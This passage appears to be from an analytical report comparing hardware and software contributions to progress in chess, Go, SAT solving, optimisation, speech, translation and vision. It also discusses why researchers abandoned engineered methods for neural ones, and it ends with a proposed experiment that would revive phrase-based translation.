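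The SAT data are better, because the competition organisers ran every solver on the same computers in 2007 and 2009 and on similar ones in 2011. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions. Solving times fell by 19% a year on average. They fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken less than a second and by 24% for those that had taken more than 100 seconds.

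In her conclusion, however, Grace puts the SAT improvement at around 10% a year. If computers double in speed every two years, hardware alone cuts solving times by 29% a year. Measured in doublings of speed, a 19% cut is about 60% as large as the hardware gain, which is within Grace's range, but a 10% cut is only about 30% as large.

Other records are biased towards success. The physics figures come from a report that argued for funding large simulations. João Marques-Silva chose a set of SAT problems to illustrate fast progress, and the time needed to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. Grace warns that many such estimates are optimistic, and she trusts competitions more than examples picked afterwards. In factoring, she couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits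 a year, but the later records also used about 10,000 times as much computing as those of 1990.

The 50–100% range is therefore a rough summary of very uneven evidence. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats it "with low confidence" and adds no new measurements.

### Algorithms from textbooks

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced the bias towards famous successes by starting from 57 textbooks. They listed 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list, and traced their improvements through more than 1,100 research papers. They counted an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly as the problem gets larger.

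For example, a simple sorting method takes about n² steps for a list of n items, while a better one takes about n · log₂(n). The gain from switching depends heavily on the length of the list, as the second column shows. The last two columns give the results for all the families.

| Problem size (n) | Speed-up from the better sorting method | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
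|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 100 | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 50,000 | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 33 million | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems with more than about a trillion items. Nearly half the families improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with one whose running time grew much more slowly.

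Hardware therefore did more than software for most textbook problems of ordinary size. People can work on a list of a billion items only because computers became large and fast enough to hold and process it, so some of the software gain at that size is due to hardware and software together.

The method also misses much of the progress in engineered AI systems. Sherry and Thompson included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which rules out chess engines and weather models. CDCL solvers and the simplex method can still take exponential time in the worst case, so most of their measured improvement since 2001 would not count either. The count can also include improvements that nobody uses. A 1990 method for multiplying matrices has a running time that grows more slowly with matrix size than that of earlier methods, but its fixed overhead is so high that Sherry and Thompson know of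 no implementation. They checked 65% of the algorithm families for this problem and found that it was rare.

### A regression on computing power

Thompson and colleagues studied computing power directly in five fields. They plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line to the points.

| Field | Data | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Variation "explained" |
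|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 programs | 242 Elo | 73 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 104 programs | 246 Elo | 74 Elo | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | 18–22 data points per forecast range | about ⅓°F less error | 0.1°F | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 systems | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2.0 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 data points | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 13 points | 85% |

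They concluded that steady progress in these fields requires exponential growth in computing power, and that computing power is usually at least as important as all other factors together. In chess, all other factors account for only 12% of the variation. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, however, Hippke put computing's share of chess progress at 30–50%.

Hippke's figure comes from running old and new versions of one engine, whereas the 88% measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. A close fit shows that ratings and computing power rose together, but not that one caused the other.

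Suppose a program's rating P depends on both computing and software:

P = a + k · c + s · t

Here c is the base-10 logarithm of computing power, t is the year, k is the gain from ten times as much computing and s is the yearly gain from better software. If c rises steadily by g a year, then t equals c/g plus a constant, and the formula becomes

P = constant + (k + s/g) · c

A regression on computing power alone therefore estimates k + s/g, which includes all the software progress. For example, suppose a tenfold increase in computing adds 100 points (k), software adds 14 points a year (s), and computing grows tenfold every ten years (g = 0.1). The fitted line then rises by 240 points per tenfold increase. Computing "explains" 100% of the variation, as would the calendar year, but it caused only 42% of the improvement.

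The real data have this problem. In the chess sample, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and computing power by 0.14 factors of ten a year. Dividing the first by the second gives 269 points per tenfold increase in computing power, close to the regression's estimate of 242. For three-day temperature forecasts, the same division gives 0.35°F and the regression gives 0.33°F. In both cases, the regression attributes nearly all the progress to computing power.

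For chess, Thompson and colleagues measured computing power by the number of positions a program searched per second. That number also rises when programmers write faster code, so it doesn't separate hardware gains from software gains.

Levy and Newborn, writing earlier about chess, made the same mistake. According to Grace, they defended the rule of 200 rating points per ply by pointing out that the best programs had gained about that much for each extra ply between 1978 and 1989. She notes that this would leave almost no room for software progress in those eleven years.

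Software did improve at other times. In the forum thread *harware vs software advances*, a tester ran 3,200 games between Houdini 1.5 and Deep Shredder 9 on the same hardware, at a twentieth of a second per move, and Houdini scored 95.9%. After a small correction for the difference between two versions of Shredder, the tester estimated a gain of about 566 points over the best engine of 2002 in nine years. That is about 63 points a year from software alone, well above the regression's average of 37.6 from all causes. Such a one-sided match between two engines may exaggerate the gap, but not enough to make software a minor factor.

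### The case for reading it as cause and effect

Thompson and colleagues accept that two rising trends can look causally linked when they aren't. Their main defence is that engineers in these fields have already shown by experiment that computing power improves performance. For example, the US weather agency might let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would give a better forecast. The agency then uses the results in its request for money to buy the machine.

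Experiments like this show that more computing power helps, which few people would dispute. They could also show how much it helps when the software stays the same, but the regression doesn't use their results.

The researchers also argue that organisations would hardly have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for larger computers without seeing a benefit. But better software can be the reason for buying a larger computer. Thompson and colleagues attribute a 2008 peak in spending on Go hardware mainly to Monte Carlo tree search, a new algorithm whose users then moved to supercomputers. In a regression, part of that algorithm's effect appears as an effect of computing power.

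A supplement to the paper checks the results by comparing changes in performance from one data point to the next with changes in computing power, rather than comparing their levels. This removes any steady trend that both share. With this method, the estimated gain in Go per tenfold increase in computing power falls only from 246 Elo to 209. In chess, it falls from 242 to 93, with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing power explain just 3% of the changes in rating. In weather forecasting, the effect is clear only for forecasts three days ahead.

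If the chess figure of 93 were right, computing would account for about 13 of the 37.6 points gained each year, or roughly a third. That is close to Hippke's range, but the margin of error is so wide that the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to three quarters. The check may also understate computing's effect, because programmers need time to adapt their software to new machines.

The oil figures show that allowing for a separate trend over time can produce implausible estimates. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, this would have raised the success rate by almost 230 points, while the fitted trend towards harder wells would have lowered it by 294. Neither change is possible, because a success rate can't move by more than 100 points. When two trends run nearly parallel, a regression can fit the data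 with large opposing effects that almost cancel, so neither effect can be taken literally.

The most useful evidence in the supplement comes from Rosetta@home, a protein-folding project whose scientists ran their software with increasing amounts of computing. On the hardest proteins, ten times as much computing raised the score by 0.3 points out of 100, according to the table of results. The text gives the gain as 3%, but even that is less than half the 6.7 points that the main regression gives for proteins of this kind. The regression compared five systems, including both versions of the neural network AlphaFold, so its estimate reflects changes in method as well as more computing.

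In the runs where the software was fixed, computing power still explained 77% of the variation in results on the hardest proteins, because nothing else varied. The percentage can therefore be high even when more computing power improves results very little.

In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". That addition makes the claim much easier to defend, because the 88% then covers the hardware gain, the joint gain and any software gain that occurred at the same time.

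### Matching an old result or reaching a new one

The comparison between software and hardware also depends on the target level of performance. Suppose an old chess program is rated 2000 on an old computer. The first doubling of speed adds 100 points, and each later doubling adds 10% less than the one before, so the program can approach 3000 but never reach it. A new program is 300 points stronger at every speed.

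| Target rating | Doublings the old program needs | Doublings the new program needs | Computing saved by the new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2300 | 3.4 | 0 | 10 times |
| 2600 | 8.7 | 3.4 | 40 times |
| 2900 | 21.9 | 8.7 | 9,000 times |
| 3100 | impossible | 15.3 | no limit |

The new program's lead is 300 points throughout, but how hardware and software compare appears to depend on the rating. If computers became 1,000 times faster over the same period, hardware looks a hundred times as valuable as software at a rating of 2300, but software looks nine times as valuable as hardware at 2900. At 3100, no amount of hardware can replace the new program.

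Real chess engines follow this pattern. At the level of the 1995 world computer championship, the software in Stockfish 8 was worth about a 50-fold increase in computing, but hardware improved far more over a similar period. According to benchmarks in Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a good home processor of 2021 ran Stockfish 8 about 11,500 times as fast as a 75 MHz Pentium of 1995. Software mattered more at the 2015 level, as the chess tests suggested.

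The regression and Hippke's test also disagree over chess partly because the regression starts with a novice-level program from 1957, while Hippke's test starts with a 2013 engine that already played far better than any human and so gained less from extra speed.

The choice of target matters even more in mixed-integer programming. The old solvers failed on many problems that the new ones finished quickly, so the software gain on those problems has no definite size.

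### The same problem in neural networks

Learned methods also improve with both more computing power and better software, and researchers find the two effects just as hard to separate. Ho and co-authors compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. This estimate may overstate software's contribution. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that efficient models also tended to be large, and that correcting for this could reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten.

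Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain by experiment. They removed individual improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. Even with published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the total for small models stayed below 100.

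Much of the missing gain appears only at large scale. The researchers estimate that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 models and 352 at that of 2023 models. They reach a total of 3,360 by including several smaller improvements and a better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more for large models. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale. At a very small scale, the total might be only about 20, less than the factor of 32 that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

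The largest figures are extrapolations from networks with at most 29 million parameters. They also depend on the researchers having tuned both designs equally well, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve how the LSTM scales.

The choice of comparison can even affect whether algorithms appear to improve at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a mixture-of-experts model, a network that uses only some of its parts for each input, and assume it is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every size. Larger and larger versions therefore show no algorithmic progress relative to the Transformer, but appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM.

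### Go before Monte Carlo search

Most hand-engineered systems had obvious ways to use a faster computer. Traditional Go programs, which relied on hand-written patterns and rules for judging territory and the safety of groups of stones, had far fewer.

Looking further ahead took much more computation, especially in Go. After one move by each side, there are about 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. A typical Go position offers around 250 moves, and even ideal alpha-beta pruning would effectively reduce this only to about 16. Searching one more ply in the same time would therefore take four doublings of speed, compared with 2.6 in chess.

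An extra ply was also worth less in Go than in chess. In chess, a short search often shows who wins a piece, and counting the pieces gives a reasonable score. In Go, a large group of stones may survive or die depending on a fight that lasts dozens of moves. A search that stops after a few moves has to judge the outcome with handwritten rules, and a faster computer doesn't correct the mistakes in those rules.

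The record before 2000 fits this account but doesn't prove it. In the Ing Challenge, leading Go programs played strong teenagers for prizes and received extra stones as a handicap. Grace found that the smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but stayed the same for three years at another point. Overall, it fell by slightly less than one stone a year, although computers were getting much faster. She couldn't find out what hardware the programs used. Also, most Go programs were written by one or two people or a university group, so progress may have been slow partly because little work went into them.

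Monte Carlo search, introduced in 2006, let programs make much better use of extra computing time. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, where the rules determine the winner. It then spends more time on the moves that win most often. Chance typically shifts an estimated winning rate of 50% by about five percentage points with 100 random games, but by only half a point with 10,000.

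In two tests that Grace cites, doubling the computing added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and less at higher levels. A 100-point gain is enough to win about 65% of games against the same program at half the speed. The tests covered only Monte Carlo programs, so she has no comparable figure for older ones. The regression's 74 Elo per doubling doesn't describe the older programs either, because its data run from 1990s programs to DeepMind's AlphaGo.

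Monte Carlo search was also designed by humans, and its basic form needs no training, so the first method to overtake traditional Go programs was engineered rather than learned. Learned programs have since greatly widened the gap. A commenter under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* writes that the neural program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core with almost no search, and that old engines can't match this even on large clusters. The comment doesn't cite a test, but it fits what happened in the Ing Challenge.

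### The cases side by side

The table lists the most direct measurements for each engineered method. In speech recognition, translation and object detection, the doubling is in training data.

| Method | Gain per doubling | Software gain | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines with handcrafted evaluation | 225 Elo for a weak version of Stockfish 8, 24 for a strong one | about 125 Elo a year in 2013–2016, 51–60 in 2016–2020 | one engine at 13 speeds; many versions on equal hardware |
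| Traditional Go programs | not measured | not separated; slightly less than one stone a year from all causes | handicap matches |
| Go programs with Monte Carlo search | about 100 Elo, shrinking | not separated | the same program at several speeds |
| SAT solvers | no steady figure; 20 years of hardware added 27 problems for old solvers and 97 for new ones | 41 more problems on the old computer, 111 on the new one | time-leap experiment with 200 problems |
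| Linear programming | about half the solving time | 9 times faster, 2001–2020 | old and new solvers on one computer |
| Mixed-integer programming | about 4 more problems for old solvers | 50 times faster where both finish, plus 149 newly solved problems | old and new solvers on one computer |
| GMM-HMM speech recognition | 0.6–0.8 points fewer errors at a fixed model size | 4.9–6.0 points from discriminative training | one design trained on 400–2,200 hours |
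| Phrase-based translation | about 1.2 BLEU from translated text, 0.4–0.8 from plain text | not separated | systems trained on 11 amounts of text |
| Object detection with hand-designed features | about 0.6 points for rigid face templates, partly extrapolated | nearly 8 points between two versions of the part model | larger training sets; two versions on the same images |
| Physical weather models | less than 4 hours of forecast range, even if computing caused all the progress | at most a third to a half of the gain since 1989, including better use of old observations | long-term record; old forecasts rerun with newer software |

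When a study gives both gains as speed-ups, they can be compared by counting doublings. Between 2001 and 2020, hardware contributed 4.3 doublings for linear programming and software 3.2, or about 75% as many. For the mixed-integer problems that old solvers could finish, software contributed 5.6 doublings, or 130% of hardware's 4.3. The highest and lowest of these ratios both come from chess. In Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13, software contributed five doublings and hardware three, a ratio of about 170%. At the level of the 1995 chess championship, software contributed 5.6 doublings and hardware more than 13, a ratio of about 40%.

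## Flatter curve or abandoned work

The measurements above show how much each engineered method gained from more computing power or data. They don't explain why the published scores of several methods stopped rising. A method may have gained little from added resources, it may have reached its limit, or researchers may have stopped working on it. These explanations predict different starting points for the slowdown and different results if someone later resumes the work.

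### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a neural rival overtakes an engineered translation system in 2015, and nobody works on the old system again until 2025. In those ten years the available text grows 32-fold, which is five doublings. With invented slopes, the predictions are:

| Explanation | Scores before 2015 | Retraining the old system on the text of 2025 | Another few years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
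| Low slope (0.3 points per doubling) | slow, steady rise | about 1.5 points | more slow gains |
| Low ceiling | gains shrink towards zero | almost nothing | almost nothing, unless a new design removes the limit |
| Researchers left (1.2 points per doubling) | normal rise until they leave | about 6 points | further gains, some from ideas borrowed from the rival |

A hand-engineered method with a low slope keeps improving at the same rate and only looks flat beside a method that improves faster. A slowdown that begins before the faster method appears suggests that the hand-engineered one hit a ceiling, while one that begins afterwards suggests that researchers stopped working on it.

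Timing alone can mislead, however, because people also neglect methods that have no rival. Mixed-integer programming solvers had no rival but stalled for decades, until the CPLEX team resumed the work in 1998. A method can also have both a flatter curve and a history of neglect, since researchers may abandon it because it gains little from more hardware.

### When researchers switched

The best dates for the switch to neural translation come from WMT, an annual competition in which teams translate the same news stories. *Urdu-English Machine Transliteration using Neural Networks* (2020) repeats a count that teams entered one neural system in 2015 and only neural systems in 2017. This second-hand count may exaggerate a little, but the competition's own records also show a fast change.

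Machine translation researchers were still using a mix of methods in 2016. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports 102 entries from 24 institutions. The University of Edinburgh entered neural, phrase-based and syntax-based systems. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports that, among systems built only from the supplied data, human judges ranked Edinburgh's neural systems first or tied for first in seven of eight translation directions. A year later they tied for first in 11 of 12 directions, according to *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017).

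Other teams switched to neural translation too. WMT (2016) lists a paper on the Chimera translation system, "Chimera Constrained and Beaten", and WMT (2017) lists its successor, "Chimera goes neural". WMT included a tuning task in 2016 and introduced a task on training neural systems in 2017. The WMT (2017) call for papers still listed phrase-based translation as a topic, but most teams seem to have switched within about a year of the first clear neural victory.

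Researchers left phrase-based translation while it could still have improved with more text. *The JHU Machine Translation Systems for WMT 2016* (Ding, Duh and colleagues, 2016) describes a phrase-based system with language models built from up to 65 billion tokens (words or word pieces). Google had used two trillion words in 2007, about 30 times as much. That is nearly five doublings, which would have added roughly two to four BLEU points at the 0.4 to 0.8 points per doubling estimated earlier. Four points is probably too high, but a shortage of plain text didn't force anyone to stop.

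WMT's organisers choose new test sentences each year, so its scores can't show whether phrase-based progress had slowed before 2016. Progress is easier to judge in object detection, where entries from different years can be tested on the same images. Everingham and colleagues compared entries from 2009 to 2012 on the 2009 images and found that the best scores for most classes kept rising gradually. Teams led by one of the part model's designers were joint winners in 2008 and 2009 and released their code. The 2010 winners extended the model with more image features and context.

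VOC held its last competition in 2012, the year its key member, Mark Everingham, died. R-CNN appeared the following year. The competition's end therefore can't explain the small gains between 2010 and 2012, though it did remove an annual reason to keep improving part models.

In speech recognition, the record is unclear after 2004, about eight years before the neural results in Hinton and colleagues' review. The EARS programme also ended in 2004. If progress slowed in those years, either a limit to the methods or the loss of funding would explain the timing equally well.

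| Method | Gains before the rival took over | Rival takes the lead | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted chess evaluation | fell by about half after 2016 | August 2020 | heavy until 2020, then almost none |
| Speech recognition with GMM-HMMs | large until 2004, unclear afterwards | about 2012 | a major funding programme ended in 2004 |
| Part models for object detection | small from 2010 to 2012 | 2013 | many teams until 2012; a main developer then switched |
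| Phrase-based translation | still rising with more text | 2016 | nearly all entrants had switched by 2017 |

Progress in chess and object detection slowed while many people were still working on the engineered methods, so researchers leaving didn't cause the slowdowns. More likely, the methods hit a ceiling or researchers ran short of new ideas, although draws also compress ratings in chess. In translation, by contrast, researchers left a method that was still improving with more text.

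### N-gram models on trillions of words

Few people have returned to an abandoned method with modern resources. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) did so in *Infini-gram* for the n-gram language model, the component that scored fluency in phrase-based translation. They indexed five trillion tokens and removed the usual limit on the length of the sequences the model counts.

Earlier n-gram models usually stopped at five tokens because the tables became too large. A table of every five-token sequence in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes. Liu and colleagues instead sorted every position in the text by the words that follow it. All copies of a phrase, whatever its length, are then adjacent in the sorted list, so a program can count them by finding the first and the last. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took one machine with 128 processor cores about two days and used 10 terabytes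 of disk.

To predict the next token, the model finds the longest run of immediately preceding text that occurs in the collection, then checks what followed it there. For example, after "it was the best of times, it was the", a five-word model uses only "times, it was the", which many words could follow, whereas the longer match points to "worst".

This model correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in human-written text, using an index of 360 billion tokens. A five-token model built from the same 360 billion tokens predicted 29%, so the improvement came from better software. The size of the collection was less of an advance, because even five trillion tokens is only about two and a half times what Google used in 2007.

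More text also helped. Liu and colleagues measured this by mixing the n-gram model with a neural one:

P(token) = λ · P(n-gram) + (1 − λ) · P(neural)

The weight λ was higher when the longest match had always been followed by the same token, because those predictions were more reliable. The mixture's score was its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so a perfect model scores 1. Llama-2 70B, a large neural model from 2023, scored 4.65 alone, 4.20 with an index of 360 billion tokens and 3.95 with one of 1.8 trillion. Adding the larger index to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 lowered its score to 4.42, better than the 70-billion-parameter version's 4.65 without an index.

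In a separate test, Liu and colleagues halved the collection eight times. The benefit to the neural models grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, except in one subject area, where small collections didn't help. The gains from the n-gram model showed no sign of levelling off over this 256-fold range.

On Wikipedia articles created after the collection, the improvement for the 13-billion-parameter model was only 0% to 6% of the distance to a perfect score, down from 23%. A more elaborate way of choosing λ raised this to between 3% and 20%. Liu and colleagues had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the main test set, but shorter shared passages may still have increased the gains on that set.

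On its own, the n-gram model also did not compete with a neural one. It gives zero probability to some tokens that occur, which makes its perplexity infinite. Early tests suggested that combining the two models might make open-ended writing worse, because the n-gram model sometimes predicts something irrelevant and takes the text off course. The benefit of combining them also shrank as the neural models grew, from 42% for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 34% for the largest.

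For translation, the result makes a hard limit on what n-gram counts can achieve less likely. A small team quickly found a large improvement in a method that most of the field had abandoned, as the third explanation predicts. But better fluency scores wouldn't fix a phrase table that treats related phrases as unrelated entries, so the experiment can't show how close a modern phrase-based system would come to a neural one.

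### Retuned baselines

Neglect can also make an old method look worse than it is if researchers compare a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined this problem in recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. A follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), reproduced 12 neural methods that prestigious conferences had published between 2015 and 2018. Conceptually simple methods, such as recommending whatever users with similar tastes have liked, could beat 11 of them.

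*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) raises similar doubts about metric learning, in which researchers train networks to give similar items similar descriptions. Both the older and newer metric learning methods are learned, and many of the simple recommenders also fit their numbers to data, so neither case is a comparison between engineered and learned systems.

The warning about baselines does apply here. In the 2012 speech comparison, for example, the neural network's lead shrinks by more than half when it is compared with Cambridge's better-engineered system from 2004. Poor tuning can also hurt the newer method, as Sennrich and Zhang showed in machine translation.

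Weak baselines are a less convincing explanation for the neural systems' wins at WMT. Several teams entered phrase-based systems they had spent years refining, and people judged the translations. Edinburgh's researchers could also compare neural translations with those from their university's own phrase-based system. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap, but carelessness by the other teams wasn't the only reason the neural systems won.

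### The hardware lottery

Even when two methods have the same slope, one can fall behind because new hardware gives it fewer useful doublings. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the long delay before deep neural networks succeeded. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but the networks didn't gain wide acceptance for another two decades. She largely blames ordinary processors. Training a deep network is mostly matrix multiplication, but processors of that period executed instructions one at a time and fetched data from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics processors (GPUs) can do many of the multiplications at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train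 a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Engineered search programs, by contrast, gained less from newer hardware. From the mid-2000s, single-core processor speed grew much more slowly, and chipmakers instead added cores and built more parallel chips. GPUs suit these programs badly because a chess engine or SAT solver follows a different path at each branch, and the result of one branch often determines whether the next is worth examining.

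Hooker cites a thousandfold increase in processor performance between 1980 and 2010, or ten doublings in thirty years. In Koch and colleagues' tests of linear programming, one core of a modern computer was about 20 times as fast as a Pentium III from around 2000. That is 4.3 doublings in about two decades, compared with 6.7 at the earlier rate. GPUs made training neural networks ten to a hundred times faster, according to Hinton and colleagues, or another three to seven doublings. By this rough calculation, if neural and hand-engineered programs gained the same amount per doubling, the neural ones would still have improved more.

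However, this argument doesn't explain which methods lost. SAT and mixed-integer programming solvers depend heavily on branching, yet no learned method has replaced them. Stockfish's neural evaluation beat the handcrafted one on a single CPU core, though producing its training data took far more hardware.

The engineered methods that lost in speech, translation and vision could often use parallel machines. Engineers had already spread GMM training and n-gram counting over many computers. A part model compares the same templates with thousands of positions in an image, and GPUs do this kind of repetitive arithmetic well. Hardware gave neural networks an advantage in these fields, but it didn't stop the older methods from improving.

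Engineered methods also benefited from the hardware lottery in earlier decades. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on systems that applied logical rules, and Hooker notes that these suited the popular programming languages LISP and Prolog. Several specialized computers of the 1980s and early 1990s were also designed for logic programs and were poorly suited to neural networks.

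Learned methods can also lose the hardware lottery, since the outcome depends on how well a method suits the available chips, whether people or training supplied its knowledge. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other chips built for large matrix multiplications. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for Transformers could likewise lead researchers to neglect language models that generate text by diffusion.

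Popularity can then reinforce the advantage. According to Hooker, developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so companies mostly build for methods that already have many users. Chess was an exception, because a company could win publicity by beating a human champion. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing software for planned chips and creating a market for them. But when a method has hardly any researchers left, they can't do much of either.

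### Are departures evidence of low returns?

Researchers may have left engineered methods because they correctly expected little from staying. If so, their leaving is evidence that these methods improved only slowly with more hardware. The researchers knew the methods well, and their careers depended on choosing productive work. Edinburgh had run both kinds of translation system, and Ross Girshick had helped design the part model before he led the work on R-CNN.

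How strong the evidence is depends on how often researchers would also leave a method with a good slope. Suppose an observer initially thinks a low slope and a good one are equally likely. If researchers would leave 90% of low-slope methods and 60% of good ones when a strong rival appears, their departure raises the probability of a low slope to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

If researchers would also leave 85% of the good methods, the probability rises only to 51%. Almost everyone in translation switched at once, but that is informative only if they would have stayed with a good method.

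Researchers had a good reason to switch to neural translation even if phrase-based systems were still improving steadily with more data. In 2017 Edinburgh's new techniques raised its neural systems' scores by 2.2 to 5 BLEU points over that year's baselines. The phrase-based system in Koehn and Knowles's experiment gained 1.2 points with each doubling of its translated text, so it would have needed roughly 4 to 18 times as much text for a similar gain. The languages and tests differ, but a researcher could clearly expect faster progress from a year of work on neural translation. The prospect of faster progress is little evidence that phrase-based systems had stopped improving.

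Researchers also follow one another, which Everingham and colleagues considered the biggest risk of running a competition like VOC. The safest way to enter was to improve slightly on last year's winner, and a promising new method could disappear because it didn't immediately beat mature ones. Herding could also slow progress on an engineered method before any rival arrives, if many teams work on minor variations of the same design.

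VOC's segmentation contest, in which programs labelled every pixel, shows that people can leave a field while it is still progressing. The contest had twelve entries in 2009, but only three organisations took part in 2012, even though the best accuracy rose steadily throughout. Everingham and colleagues suggest that existing methods had become so good that newcomers with original ideas found it hard to compete.

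Funding and fashion have similar effects. The end of EARS removed a major source of new telephone speech, regardless of the slope of the GMM-HMM curve. In recommender systems, neural methods came to dominate the literature even though simpler techniques could beat most of the neural methods that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reproduced.

Neural networks are an even clearer warning against treating abandoned work as proof of a flat curve. Most AI researchers worked on other methods for decades, but neural networks turned out to work well once they ran on GPUs. Deep networks did gain little from the computers of the time, so leaving a method can be sensible on current hardware even if the method would perform much better on later machines.

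### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Hooker points out that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Researchers could still test some of the competing explanations by reviving an abandoned method under controlled conditions. Phrase-based translation would be a good choice because its software is public and its earlier data curves provide a starting point.

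Researchers would first take a good system from about 2015, keep its design fixed, and train it on increasing amounts of text, up to several trillion words for the language model. Steady gains would be evidence against a ceiling, and their size would show the slope of the curve. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with larger models and suitable settings, because a model of fixed size can stop improving before the design reaches its limit.

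Next, they would recruit translation researchers and randomly assign them to improve either the phrase-based system or a neural system from the same year, with equal time and money. Random assignment would stop the most enthusiastic or capable people from all choosing one side. Before starting, everyone would forecast how much each system would improve. Using new stories for the test would prevent either team from tuning its system to the test answers.

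If the phrase-based team made large gains that most forecasters had not expected, herding or excessive pessimism would better explain why researchers abandoned the approach than low returns would. Small gains that matched the forecasts would support the researchers' decision to leave. A second round in which both teams could use only ordinary processors would show how much of the neural system's advantage came from GPUs.

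The rules would have to keep neural components out of the phrase-based system. Ding and colleagues had already added some to their system in 2016, and a team trying to improve the old design today would have good reason to replace its parts with neural ones, one by one.
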